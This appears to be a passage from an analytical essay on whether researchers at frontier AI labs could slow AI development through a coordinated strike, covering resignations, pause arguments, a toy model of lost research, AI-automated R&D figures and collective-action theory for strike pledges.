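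Jacob Coxon had worked for three years on methods of training models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. In his resignation post he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, but that he worried about what a company under pressure would do later. He also described a sometimes excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China that helped to justify continuing.

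Coxon's posts reached a huge audience overnight, according to Fortune (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found the departure more striking because Anthropic had made responsible development a core part of its identity. Public resignations were no longer new. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) had described a wave of departures and warnings in February. This time, colleagues backed the warning and added to it. Evan Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were more worried.

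Hubinger's and Marks's posts can be used to argue for or against resigning. Both spoke as bluntly as Coxon had and kept their jobs, so at Anthropic, at least, an employee did not have to resign to be frank. But both were responding to Coxon, and they might have said less, or said it later, if nobody had left.

Amodei published the first of the two pacing essays soon afterwards, and Altman backed the plan. Pachocki's warning about scaling had come out before Coxon resigned, so the leaders' views were already shifting and Coxon may not deserve the credit. The Trump administration did not change its position, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in the same week, "We can't pause", because China would not.

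David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left the company four weeks later and explained his decision in an essay for The Atlantic. Constantin quotes his statement that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", which Robinson argued no longer works as AI becomes more capable. Robinson wrote that his colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but that the company was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. He wanted AI firms to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models.

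Robinson's resignation persuaded people who knew him largely because of his reputation. Matias (2026) called him one of the most principled and pragmatic people he knew, and wrote that when such a person finds a problem "too endemic to solve from the inside", others need to act. A patient insider's resignation is stronger evidence of a problem than a habitual critic's, because a patient insider would have stayed if staying seemed to be working. The loss is also greater when a patient insider leaves. Coxon gave up a job he had held for four months, in which he can hardly have had much influence yet. When Robinson left, OpenAI lost someone whose job had been to make its safety work visible to outsiders.

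Resignations would also deprive a strike campaign of potential signatories. Imagine a lab with 1,000 researchers, 300 of them seriously worried, and a conditional pledge that takes effect at 250 signatures. If 60 of the worried researchers resign and only one in ten of their replacements is worried, 246 worried researchers remain. Even if all of them sign, the pledge can't take effect unless the departures make at least four of the others worried enough to sign. A resignation as widely read as Coxon's might well do that, but most resignations get far less attention.

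Coxon and Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind researcher, both signed the July letter before they left, so both had tried persuasion first. Coxon's post asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions", rather than simply telling them to leave too. Strikers could quote that line unchanged, because people who call for different conditions usually mean to keep their jobs.

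### Carrying on

Many researchers see nothing to protest. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) describes some who believe people will always be able to outsmart and control AI models, however powerful the models become.

Amodei grants that the risks are serious, but he thinks their size depends on how carefully developers train, test and guard their models, and that the right choices can make the risks "very small". On this view, a careful developer who stops work leaves AI development to careless ones. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that developers could not build it safely.

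According to Nolan, executives at Anthropic and OpenAI also say that more powerful models seem better at doing what users intend most of the time, although the consequences can be worse when they fail to. Both companies hope that stronger models will help make their successors safe. If the companies are right, a halt to capability work would delay safety work too.

Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI speeding up the research. He and his colleagues would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. One person quoted by thezvi used to think a slowdown was pointless, but was shocked by how much AI agents were speeding up the best alignment researchers and came to think six extra months might decide the outcome. A pause on new training runs would let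 those researchers keep using the agents they already have.

People who want to carry on often have medicine in mind. Amodei started out as a biologist hoping to treat major diseases. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI would end all death on the day it arrived, a six-month delay would result in 30 million deaths, or about 0.4% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the delay would save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.4 percentage points. If AI would prevent one death in 20, which would still be an enormous achievement, the threshold falls to about 0.02 points.

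Nolan cites a 2022 survey by AI Impacts in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%. A delay that removed a tenth of that risk would pass even the first test. The benefits of speed alone are therefore a weak argument against a six-month pause for anyone who accepts the survey's figure and expects a pause to help, but a strong one for anyone who thinks the danger is close to zero or that a pause would not reduce it. The calculation also counts only deaths, so it omits other harms, such as any additional poverty and ordinary illness caused by the delay.

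### Whether staff have the right to decide

Another objection applies even if the strikers are right about the danger. The proposed strike would let a few thousand unelected, highly paid specialists, most of them in a few cities, settle a question that affects everyone. People with diseases that AI might help cure would have no say, nor would voters who had weighed the risks and wanted development to continue. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July letter, strongly agrees with the company's stated view that democratic processes, not individual labs, should set the pace of progress. Wolfe was writing about labs, but the principle also applies to their employees.

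Mo Abu Baker has said that a few thousand researchers could "mandate" a pause. One objection is that nobody elected those researchers. President Trump has dismissed the calls for a slowdown, so strikers in the United States who tried to impose a pause would be working against the declared policy of an elected government.

Strikers have two replies. The first is that the companies have no mandate either. No electorate voted for the training run that OpenAI began on 28 August. Wright points out that OpenAI and Anthropic could slow down without the government's approval, yet have kept training more powerful systems. If building the technology does not require a public vote, it is hard to see why declining to build it should. The companies have also tried to influence what lawmakers decide. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals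 for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

The second reply is that strikers withhold only their own labour, and an individual researcher needs no mandate to do that. The law permits companies to train large models but does not oblige any particular engineer to help. A lab could hire other people, and a government that wanted the work to continue could pay for it.

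This reply is partly right, but it matters how many people take part. One shopkeeper may refuse to sell bread, but if all the bakers in a town agree to refuse, they have power over everyone who eats. Strikers hope for that kind of power, because a walkout that the labs could easily get round would achieve little. The usual defence of the right to strike is that each worker is weak alone, which hardly describes a researcher with a pay package worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The more convinced strikers are that nobody can replace them, the less they can defend the strike by saying that they are merely staying at home.

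The objection is much weaker if the strikers demand time or information and leave the final decision to others. Wolfe argues that democratic decisions about AI are impossible while the public and policymakers lack information about frontier training and its risks. Staff could strike until their company published that information and stopped lobbying against audits, or they could demand a six-month limit that would end early if Congress passed a law on the subject. It would be difficult to call either demand a seizure of power, though an indefinite halt that only the strikers could lift would be much closer to one.

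Some supporters would add that people can end a pause whenever they change their minds but cannot undo extinction, so those who want to take the irreversible risk should be the ones to seek permission. This argument has some merit, but a delay is also irreversible for anyone who dies of a disease that AI would have cured in time, and the strikers would not have asked for those people's permission either.

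## How much a walkout would slow AI development

A walkout puts pressure on a lab only if it disrupts the lab's work. Supporters and sceptics disagree about how much disruption it would cause. The effect would differ for the training run already under way, the preparation of the next one, and the research that improves later models.

### The current run, the next run and later models

Once a training run has started, it needs little human labor. A small crew can monitor it in shifts, and managers who used to do the job could fill in for some of the strikers.

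AI can also do some of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and a little text about the problem. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure debugging setting behind the crashes and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken two or three days. In *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026), an OpenAI employee said the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with people directing the experiments and AI systems running them. A frontier run is bigger and more expensive than an experiment, so it may still need an experienced crew. But a two-week strike would probably not stop a frontier run unless almost everyone on that crew joined.

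The next run depends on many more people, who try out designs on small models, assemble the data and write the tests. Their absence delays the run only if the lab is waiting for them. Suppose a new data centre opens on 1 March and the researchers would have been ready by 10 February. A strike that sets them back ten days would not delay the run. If they would have been ready only on 1 March, the same strike would delay the run by ten days and leave very expensive chips idle. Strikers would therefore do best to walk out in the last weeks before a planned run. Staff are likely to know the start date, although the public seldom does.

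A long strike could slow AI most by disrupting research on later models, but managers would notice that disruption least at first. A lab that loses a month of research can still release the models it has already trained, and the missing improvements show up only months later. Lost research is therefore a weak bargaining tool in a strike meant to last two weeks.

### A simple model of lost research

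Suppose the speed of AI progress is proportional to H^a, where H is the amount of human research labour and a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of that labour. Nobody has measured a, so this model is only illustrative. A lab that loses a tenth of its researchers would lose a tenth of its speed if a is 1, but almost none if a is close to 0. The value of a is probably below 1, because the researchers who stay can drop the least promising projects and share out the absent researchers' chips.

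If 30% of the researchers leave, H falls to 0.7 of its former level. At a = 0.5, progress slows by about 16%, since 0.7^0.5 is about 0.84. At a = 0.2, it slows by about 7%. Over 60 days, the lab loses about 10 days of progress if a = 0.5 and about 4 days if a = 0.2.

| Share of researchers who leave | Slowdown at a = 0.5 | Days lost in 60 | Slowdown at a = 0.2 | Days lost in 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
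| 5% | 2.5% | 1.5 | 1% | 0.6 |
| 30% | 16% | 10 | 7% | 4 |
| 50% | 29% | 18 | 13% | 8 |
| 90% | 68% | 41 | 37% | 22 |

About 5% of the labs' staff signed the July letter on pacing. If the same share of researchers went on strike for two months, a lab would lose a day and a half at most. In Mo Abu Baker's shorter strike, of two weeks to a month, it would lose two to five days even if 30% joined and a were 0.5.

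These losses are small compared with what strikers would be asking for. Suppose they demanded that a lab make no progress for 180 days. If the lab refused, it would lose 10 days of progress for every 60 days of the strike, so the strike would have to last about three years before the lab lost as much progress as it would by agreeing. A milder demand, such as a ceiling on the size of training runs, would narrow the gap because research could continue under it. If strikers insisted on the full pause, executives would need a reason besides lost progress to give in, such as bad publicity or the fear that their best people would never come back.

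Losing ten days could still hurt a lab whose rivals were working normally. It is about a quarter of the six-week delay that Dario Amodei called "very substantial" in a race this close. If staff at every leading lab struck at once, as supporters want, the field would slow more than if only one lab's staff did. But each lab would keep its place in the race, so its managers would have less to fear from waiting out the strike.

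The model also weights all researchers equally. If the 30% who left had been doing half of the valuable work, the 50% row would give a better estimate. On the other hand, strikers would keep thinking about their work, and some would return with ideas that made up part of the lost time.

### When a few people could stop everything

In the simple model, losing a few more people always slows progress a little more, and work stops completely only when the last researcher has gone. A real lab may be more fragile. If someone must check how the chips communicate before a training run, and everyone who knows how to do that is on strike, the run cannot start even if a thousand other researchers are still working.

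If a lab has 20 such essential jobs, two people can do each one, and each of those people has a 30% chance of striking independently of the others, there is about an 85% chance that at least one job has nobody left to do it. With three people per job the chance is 42%, and with five it is about 5%. So a 30% walkout that delayed one lab by ten days could halt a lab with fewer spare specialists. Close colleagues would probably strike or stay together, which raises the chance that a whole group is absent.

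The length of the strike also matters. A task that comes up once every three months may not come up at all during a two-week strike, and during a long strike someone else may have time to learn it. Good written instructions make the task faster to learn, as do AI models that can read the code and suggest what to try.

Nine-figure pay is the strongest evidence that some researchers are irreplaceable, but it does not prove that the work would stop without them. If a lab spends $10 billion a year on computing and a researcher can make all of it 2% more productive, that researcher is worth $200 million a year to the lab. If they left, the lab would carry on with computing that was 2% less productive. A DeepMind researcher's claim that labs "cannot afford strikes" is more plausible if labs depend on specialists whose jobs nobody else can do.

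AI may be creating new dependencies of this kind while removing old ones. One Anthropic employee described days when everything works and nothing they do seems to matter, and others when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". When models write most of the code, fewer people may understand it well enough to fix it. The lab could run smoothly without those people for weeks, then urgently need them when something breaks.

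### Whether people or AI models now supply the progress

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* describes algorithmic progress as reaching the same capability with less training computation, through better algorithms or data. Kaplan says that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates have typically been too high. *My picture of the present in AI* similarly estimates that perhaps 60% or 80% of progress comes from sources other than more training computation or more spending on data.

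This suggests that a walkout could slow progress, because people have to think of better algorithms and test them, whereas progress from buying more chips would continue without the strikers. But testing ideas requires computation, which Kaplan also calls "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and strikers would leave their share of the chips to colleagues who stayed. AI models also do a growing share of the thinking and testing.

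Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much AI contributes to AI development. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Greg Brockman said in April that OpenAI's models wrote or co-wrote a similar share of its code, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. In March, 130 members of its research teams estimated how much more they produced with its best model than they would without AI. The median estimate was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

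The company also tested Claude's research skills by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

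Anthropic says choosing what to work on is the part of research that people still do best. To measure models' progress at this, it collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which was shown how the session had ended, then compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's. It rated the model's suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that this comparison is unfair to the researchers because it includes only moments when they could have done better.

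Anthropic had commercial reasons to publish impressive numbers. It released them on 4 June, days after confidentially filing to go public. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some observers suspected hype.

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration in the company's own AI progress as of October, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. Google attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing and organisational investment. Yet on 29 November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster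 Gemini releases* (2026). The disagreement may be partly about words, since the article uses the term for AI that helps scientists build its successors, and people could still be steering most changes in that case. It is harder to explain how AI could be a major cause of recent gains when the company had found no significant acceleration a month earlier. The October report is probably more reliable, because it rests on measurements and Kavukcuoglu was giving an interview.

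Anthropic's 80% and Google's 88% are compatible, because one counts who wrote the code and the other counts whether a person was involved. Google's figure is more useful for judging a strike, but a cannot be calculated from either. Even if AI writes all the code, a company may still need people to direct and check its work, and a depends on how many it needs. If one person can direct twice as many AI agents when a colleague leaves, a is low. If everyone already has more code to check than they can read, a could be close to 1, however little of the code people write.

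Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude produces it. A strike by reviewers would then slow the lab unless managers let more code through without human review. Anthropic estimates that automatic review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Managers who relied on automatic review alone could keep up the pace, but many bugs would reach users.

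Outsiders have little chance of settling how much a walkout would slow AI development. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, received unusually good access to study how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to interpret what they had seen. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks that getting more from the same computation is a very large part of the acceleration. That would make algorithmic research more important, but it would not show whether people or models are doing that research.

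Even a visible jump in capabilities can be hard to explain. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd doubts that Anthropic's models improved faster because AI had made its researchers much more productive. Anthropic may have been catching up after a slow period or used an unusually large amount of computing for one model. If more computing was the cause, we can learn little from the jump about how well the lab would do without its researchers.

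### Why staff expect to lose leverage

Staff who spoke to CNN for a report of 16 September 2026 feared that their leverage would fall as AI got better at training and improving itself. One researcher who had recently left a leading company expected staff to lose much of their bargaining power because "you'll be able to replace many of the staff with models", according to Slashdot. These people know the work well, but CNN's interviewees were also worried about the dangers of AI and may not be typical of their colleagues. Their predictions could soon come true if OpenAI meets its target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

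For *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at AI companies and universities about how automation might proceed. They described three stages. In the first, AI speeds up people's work. In the second, it makes design decisions and poses research problems while people set the broad goals. In the third, it runs whole research cycles alone. Results in the third stage would improve when people stopped supervising, so a walkout would no longer slow the research and might speed it up. Of the 21 researchers who addressed the question, 12 thought that continued scaling would be enough for AI to match human researchers. Others thought it would take a breakthrough in an area such as memory, creativity or the ability to pick out true hypotheses.

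In the simple model, automation would lower a. If a fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the lab would lose 4 days instead of 10 from the same walkout of 30% for 60 days. This supports the argument for acting early, but even at a = 0.5 the direct loss would be modest unless the strikers included people whose jobs nobody else could do.

Jacobin's *Tech Workers' Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), an interview with JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine, argues that tech workers have lost much of the enormous power they had over their employers a few years ago, especially because of AI. But the best AI researchers are still scarce, so a strike that relied on them could do a lot of damage with few people, whereas one that relied on ordinary software engineers would need far more.

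### Workers who train their replacements

In April 2026 Meta installed software on employees' computers that recorded their mouse movements, keystrokes and screens to train AI. Meta was cutting about 10% of its workforce at the time, and many employees thought the data would train systems to replace them. More than 1,600 signed a petition against the programme, and by June Meta had scaled it back. *Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) uses this episode to introduce an economic model of workers who teach AI systems to do their jobs.

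Their model has one firm and one worker who cares only about money. The worker can shirk, producing nothing; work in a way that lets the AI system learn; or obstruct, doing the job properly while keeping the system from learning. A worker might obstruct by giving no context when diagnosing a problem, or by dealing with customers on unrecorded channels. The firm can dismiss a worker it catches shirking and immediately hire an identical replacement.

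The threat of dismissal normally keeps people working because their job is worth more to them than unemployment. The threat is weaker when a worker is training a replacement, because cooperating also ends the job. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the firm takes a year on average to catch a shirker, while a cooperative worker takes two years on average to finish training the system. Shirking then adds only half as much risk of losing the job as it would without the AI system, so the job must be worth twice as much to the worker for the threat to have the same effect.

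In Gans and Landry's model, a worker can obstruct the training of an AI system, so the firm has to pay more and the worker is better off than if the system did not exist. A firm that pays only wages may train the system more slowly than it could, because training too fast makes obstruction worthwhile unless the firm raises pay, and beyond a certain speed the extra pay outweighs the firm's gain. Nobody actually obstructs in the model, but the possibility still limits the pace. A large enough bonus on completion removes both the worker's gain and the delay, if the worker trusts the firm to pay it. The firm has an incentive not to pay, since it can deny that this particular worker's cooperation completed the system.

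The model only partly fits AI researchers. It includes no joint action, and it assumes that identical replacements are instantly available, which excludes the scarce specialists on whom a strike might depend. A lab's AI systems can also learn from many people and other sources, so one researcher who withholds knowledge will hardly slow them. Higher pay would not address a researcher's fear that the finished system will kill people.

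Gans and Landry's model describes one form of protest fairly well. The covert "research strike" that some DeepMind staff have considered is close to what the model calls obstruction. The model implies that the mere possibility of obstruction could slow a lab, as long as managers cannot easily detect it. Company shares weaken the incentive to obstruct, much as a completion bonus would, because researchers who own them stand to gain if automation succeeds. Researchers can also preserve their leverage more simply, by not writing down everything they know, so a lab that expects a strike has reason to pay them to write it down.

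### Hiring, poaching and the other workers a lab needs

A lab could try to replace strikers, but the best candidates already work for its rivals. Hiring one of them and teaching them an unfamiliar codebase may well take longer than a two-week strike. Moving people from product teams would be quicker, and they would already know some of the company's systems. In an open-ended strike, the lab would have time to do both.

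Poaching can also move research to another company without slowing it much. If there are two equal labs, with a = 0.5 at each, and 30% of the researchers at one stay at home, the labs' combined progress falls by about 8%. If those researchers join the other lab instead, it falls by only about 1%, because their new employer speeds up nearly as much as the old one slows down. Strikers who mean to return to their old jobs would not join a rival, but strikers who lost their jobs might. Employers probably worry most about losing researchers permanently. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep their best researchers.

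Other workers can disrupt a lab too. In late August 2026 Anthropic told its San Francisco staff to work from home for two days because Allied Universal, which employs guards at its offices, had warned of a strike. The guards' union said it had neither authorised nor threatened a strike on those days, according to The News International. Emptying the office would not necessarily have stopped any training, since researchers can work from home and the chips are in data centres elsewhere. Technicians at those data centres replace failed chips and keep the power and cooling running, so a walkout by them could disrupt a training run sooner than a walkout by most of the researchers. But many of the technicians work for other companies, and none of the four strike proposals includes them.

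## Whether enough staff would commit

A walkout by 5% of a lab's researchers would hardly slow its work, so organisers need either far more people or a few specialists whose jobs nobody else can do. Most of these people would be reluctant to stop work alone. A conditional pledge, which commits signatories to strike only if enough others sign, addresses that reluctance fairly well but does much less about people who would be happy to let others strike.

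### Why a worried researcher might stay at work

*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) describes a town facing a flood. Only a dike at least six feet high will save the town. If everyone helps build the dike, each resident gains 900. A resident who stays at home while the others build gains 950, and one who builds alone loses 100.

Residents may therefore stay at home for two reasons. Some expect nobody else to come and don't want to waste their effort, which is the assurance problem. Others expect the dike to be built without them and want the extra 50, which is free riding. A worried researcher could stay at work for either reason.

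Suppose a strike succeeds only if at least k people take part. Let b be what success is worth to one researcher, including the value they place on other people's safety, and let c be what striking costs them. If k others strike, the researcher gets b without joining. Joining changes the result only if exactly k − 1 others join, so striking outright pays only if

P(exactly k − 1 others join) × b > c

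If that probability is 1%, b must exceed 100c. For someone who would lose a month's pay, success would have to be worth more than eight years' pay.

### What a conditional pledge changes

Someone who signs a conditional pledge stops work only if the number of signatures reaches the trigger, so they risk c only when at least k − 1 others have signed. Signing pays if

P(exactly k − 1 others join) × b > P(at least k − 1 others join) × c

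If the probabilities are 1% and 5%, b must exceed only 5c. With the same beliefs about their colleagues, the researcher needs success to be worth more than five months' pay, rather than more than eight years'.

This assumes that signing itself carries no risk. If there is also a 5% chance that the employer finds out and imposes a loss of c on the researcher, the expected loss doubles and b must exceed 10c. Secrecy therefore strongly affects whether people sign.

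The pledge doesn't stop free riding, which gets worse as more people sign. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, each 25% likely to sign, and the pledge takes effect at 250 signatures. For any one researcher, the chance that at least 249 others sign is a little over half, but the chance that exactly 249 do, which would make that researcher's signature decisive, is only about 3%. A researcher who cares only about changing the result would therefore sign only if the benefit of the strike (b) were more than about 18 times their loss from taking part (c). Once 300 people have signed, one more signature makes almost no difference.

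The mayor in Tabarrok's example could prevent free riding by promising to build the dike only if every resident agrees to help. But then a single refusal would stop the dike from being built, and the town would flood. A strike pledge that required every employee to join would fail the same way, because in a lab of 1,000 people somebody will refuse.

Many people are less calculating than the inequality assumes. *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) cites an analysis of 18 laboratory studies in which 62% of contributors were conditional cooperators, meaning that they gave if others gave. Such people might strike alongside their colleagues even when the strike would succeed without them. But participants in laboratory games risk much less than strikers would, so the share could be lower at an AI lab.

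Some people will also sign the pledge and then keep working. When the trigger is reached, each signer has to decide again whether to accept the consequences of striking, and nobody can force them to strike. If four in five keep their word, organisers who need 250 strikers must collect about 313 signatures. Even that may be too few, because strikers who see other signers still working may go back to work themselves.

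Publishing the names at that point, as the May 2026 draft proposes, would put some pressure on signers to keep their promise. However, the draft also lets them come in but do only safety work, and colleagues would find it hard to tell whether they were sticking to that.

### How a strike could spread or stall

People often wait to see what others do. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter suggests strikes as one application. Teachers without tenure, for example, should have higher thresholds than teachers with it, because they are easier to punish.

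Granovetter imagines a crowd of 100 people, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others have started. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1. The two of them bring in a third, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, nobody joins the first person and the riot ends there. A newspaper might describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

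A conditional pledge could restart the stalled crowd. The person with a threshold of 0 and the two people with a threshold of 2 would each act in a group of three. If they signed a pledge that took effect once three people had signed, they would start together. The person with a threshold of 3 would then follow, and the remaining 96 would join in turn.

A trigger of k works if at least k people are willing to act alongside k − 1 others. Organisers can therefore set the trigger too low as well as too high. Suppose 40 people at a lab would stop work if at least 100 people did, and another 300 would stop only if at least 250 did. A pledge with a trigger of 100 would get 40 signatures and fail, while one with a trigger of 250 would get 340 and succeed. Organisers could avoid guessing by letting each signer name their own minimum, and calling the strike once they had a group large enough to meet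 the minimum of everyone in it.

Granovetter's example probably exaggerates how much depends on one person. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, ran simulations in which people sometimes acted before the number of others acting reached their threshold, or held back after it did. A small amount of this randomness made the outcome much less sensitive to who was in the group. It also let some groups with too few instigators get started, especially large ones. The simulated people could also drop out again, as strikers can.

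Organisers would also struggle to learn people's thresholds. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, argues that people who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak. The government then seems secure until a small event makes the opposition look stronger. A few people speak out, which makes it safer for others to do so, and support for the government can collapse. In September 1977, 16 months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study judged the Shah's position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted as late as spring 1978 that it would succeed.

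The people in Kuran's model ignore their own effect on the outcome because it is tiny. They weigh the social rewards of backing one side against the discomfort of misrepresenting what they think. If lab staff behave like this, a strike could grow even though nobody expects their own participation to decide the outcome. Their choices would depend more on whether joining has become normal among their colleagues.

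A quiet workplace is therefore weak evidence that staff would refuse to strike. But staff might also be quiet because they are content, and Kuran's examples include only revolutions that happened. At a lab whose leaders often talk about catastrophe, employees might also express more worry than they feel to fit in, and a call to give up pay would show the difference between their stated and actual worry.

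### Whether a strike fund could help

Tabarrok's solution to the assurance problem is the dominant assurance contract, in which an organiser asks people to contribute to something that will benefit all of them. If enough people accept, they pay and the project goes ahead. If too few accept, nobody pays, and everyone who accepted gets a bonus. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives the example of a donor who would pay $80 towards something worth $100 to them. The donor gains $20 if the project succeeds and the bonus if it fails. When the project needs every donor, each does better by accepting, whatever they expect the others to do, so in theory everyone accepts and the organiser never has to pay the bonus.

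Cason and colleagues tested a version of this with groups of ten people, who had two minutes to pledge money to a project. The project needed 300 experimental dollars and was worth between 20 and 100 to each person. Without a bonus, campaigns that started slowly failed, usually by a wide margin. When they offered a 20% bonus on pledges made in the first half of the campaign, the success rate rose by more than 50%. People kept pledging in the second half, when pledges no longer earned a bonus.

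*Breaking Ground* (2026) describes a later experiment by the same three economists that is closer to a strike, because people who didn't join could earn more than people who did. In the second half of the sessions, groups reached the threshold nearly twice as often with a bonus as without one.

A strike fund could promise each signer a bonus, F, if the pledge had not reached its trigger by a certain date. Signing would then pay if

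P(exactly k − 1 others join) × b + P(fewer than k − 1 others join) × F > P(at least k − 1 others join) × c

With the earlier probabilities of 1% and 5%, a researcher for whom b is 3c and c is $50,000 would not sign without a bonus, but a little over $1,000 would be enough to persuade them. In the lab of 1,000, where the pledge is slightly more likely than not to reach its trigger, the same researcher would need about $48,000, because the strike is more likely to happen and the bonus is less likely to be paid. A modest fund could therefore help collect early signatures but would do little to persuade people once success looked likely.

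Bonuses could also attract insincere pledges. A commenter on *The economics of the asteroid deflection problem* pointed out that people who don't care about a project may pledge in the hope that it fails and they get the bonus. If enough lab employees did this, they could trigger a strike they never intended to join. A bonus would also weaken the message that signers were ready to make a sacrifice, and the fund would have to find a way to pay them without revealing who they were.

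Ordinary strike pay has fewer of these problems, because it goes only to people who stop work. It also reduces c when signers must decide whether to keep their promise. A fund would probably do best to keep most of its money for strike pay and offer early signers at most a small bonus.

### The May 2026 design, step by step

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* begins with the survey of lab staff, which would also ask unwilling people what stops them from signing. Because honest answers could endanger people's jobs, the writer expects the survey to need approval from an institutional review board, a US committee that checks the ethics of research on people. Before starting, the organisers would therefore need to partner with a university or research organisation and explain how they would protect respondents.

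An existing survey addresses part of this problem. AIWI, a non-profit that campaigns for employee protections in AI, surveys staff at six labs, with ethics approval from Coventry University. It uses targeted recruitment, asks small questions that only an insider should be able to answer, and looks for inconsistent responses, rather than asking respondents to prove where they work. However, AIWI promises to collect no metadata but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, which could worry a cautious employee.

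These checks may be good enough for a survey, where a few impostors would hardly change the percentages, but the same few could set off a pledge's trigger. Signers would therefore have to prove where they work. The writer admits to having no real way to check this safely, and doubts that anyone can verify a work email address without risk, because a confirmation message would pass through the employer's systems.

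*What if AI safety employees unionised* proposes a joint promise to resign if a company crosses agreed red lines. It suggests having a third party hold the signers' names, or using encryption like that of Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault that contacts a lawyer only when enough people have named the same person. Such encryption could hide the names, even from the organisers, until the pledge reached its trigger, but it would not prove that the signers worked at a lab.

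Staff might be able to sign without being identified if one organisation checked employment and issued anonymous tokens, and another counted the tokens used to sign. If hundreds of employees had already collected tokens to answer a harmless survey, having one would reveal little about whether someone had signed. The organisation checking employment would still know who had asked for a token, so staff would have to trust it.

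The public tallies would let signers see when the trigger was close and make plans, but employers could see this too. Disguising the labs' names might not conceal their identities for long. If the count for "Org. C" jumped the day after a scandal at one company, people could guess which company it was. Monthly updates would hide more but would also make it harder for signers to see the campaign growing.

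The draft sets the same trigger, N, for every lab, although the labs differ in size. According to the LinkedIn figures quoted by thezvi, Anthropic had 5,567 employees in July 2026 and OpenAI had 10,473. A trigger of 100 would be 1.8% of Anthropic's staff but 1% of OpenAI's. It would also give a recruiter the same weight as someone who runs pretraining. A better trigger would be a share of each lab's capability staff, if the organisers could find out how many such staff each lab has.

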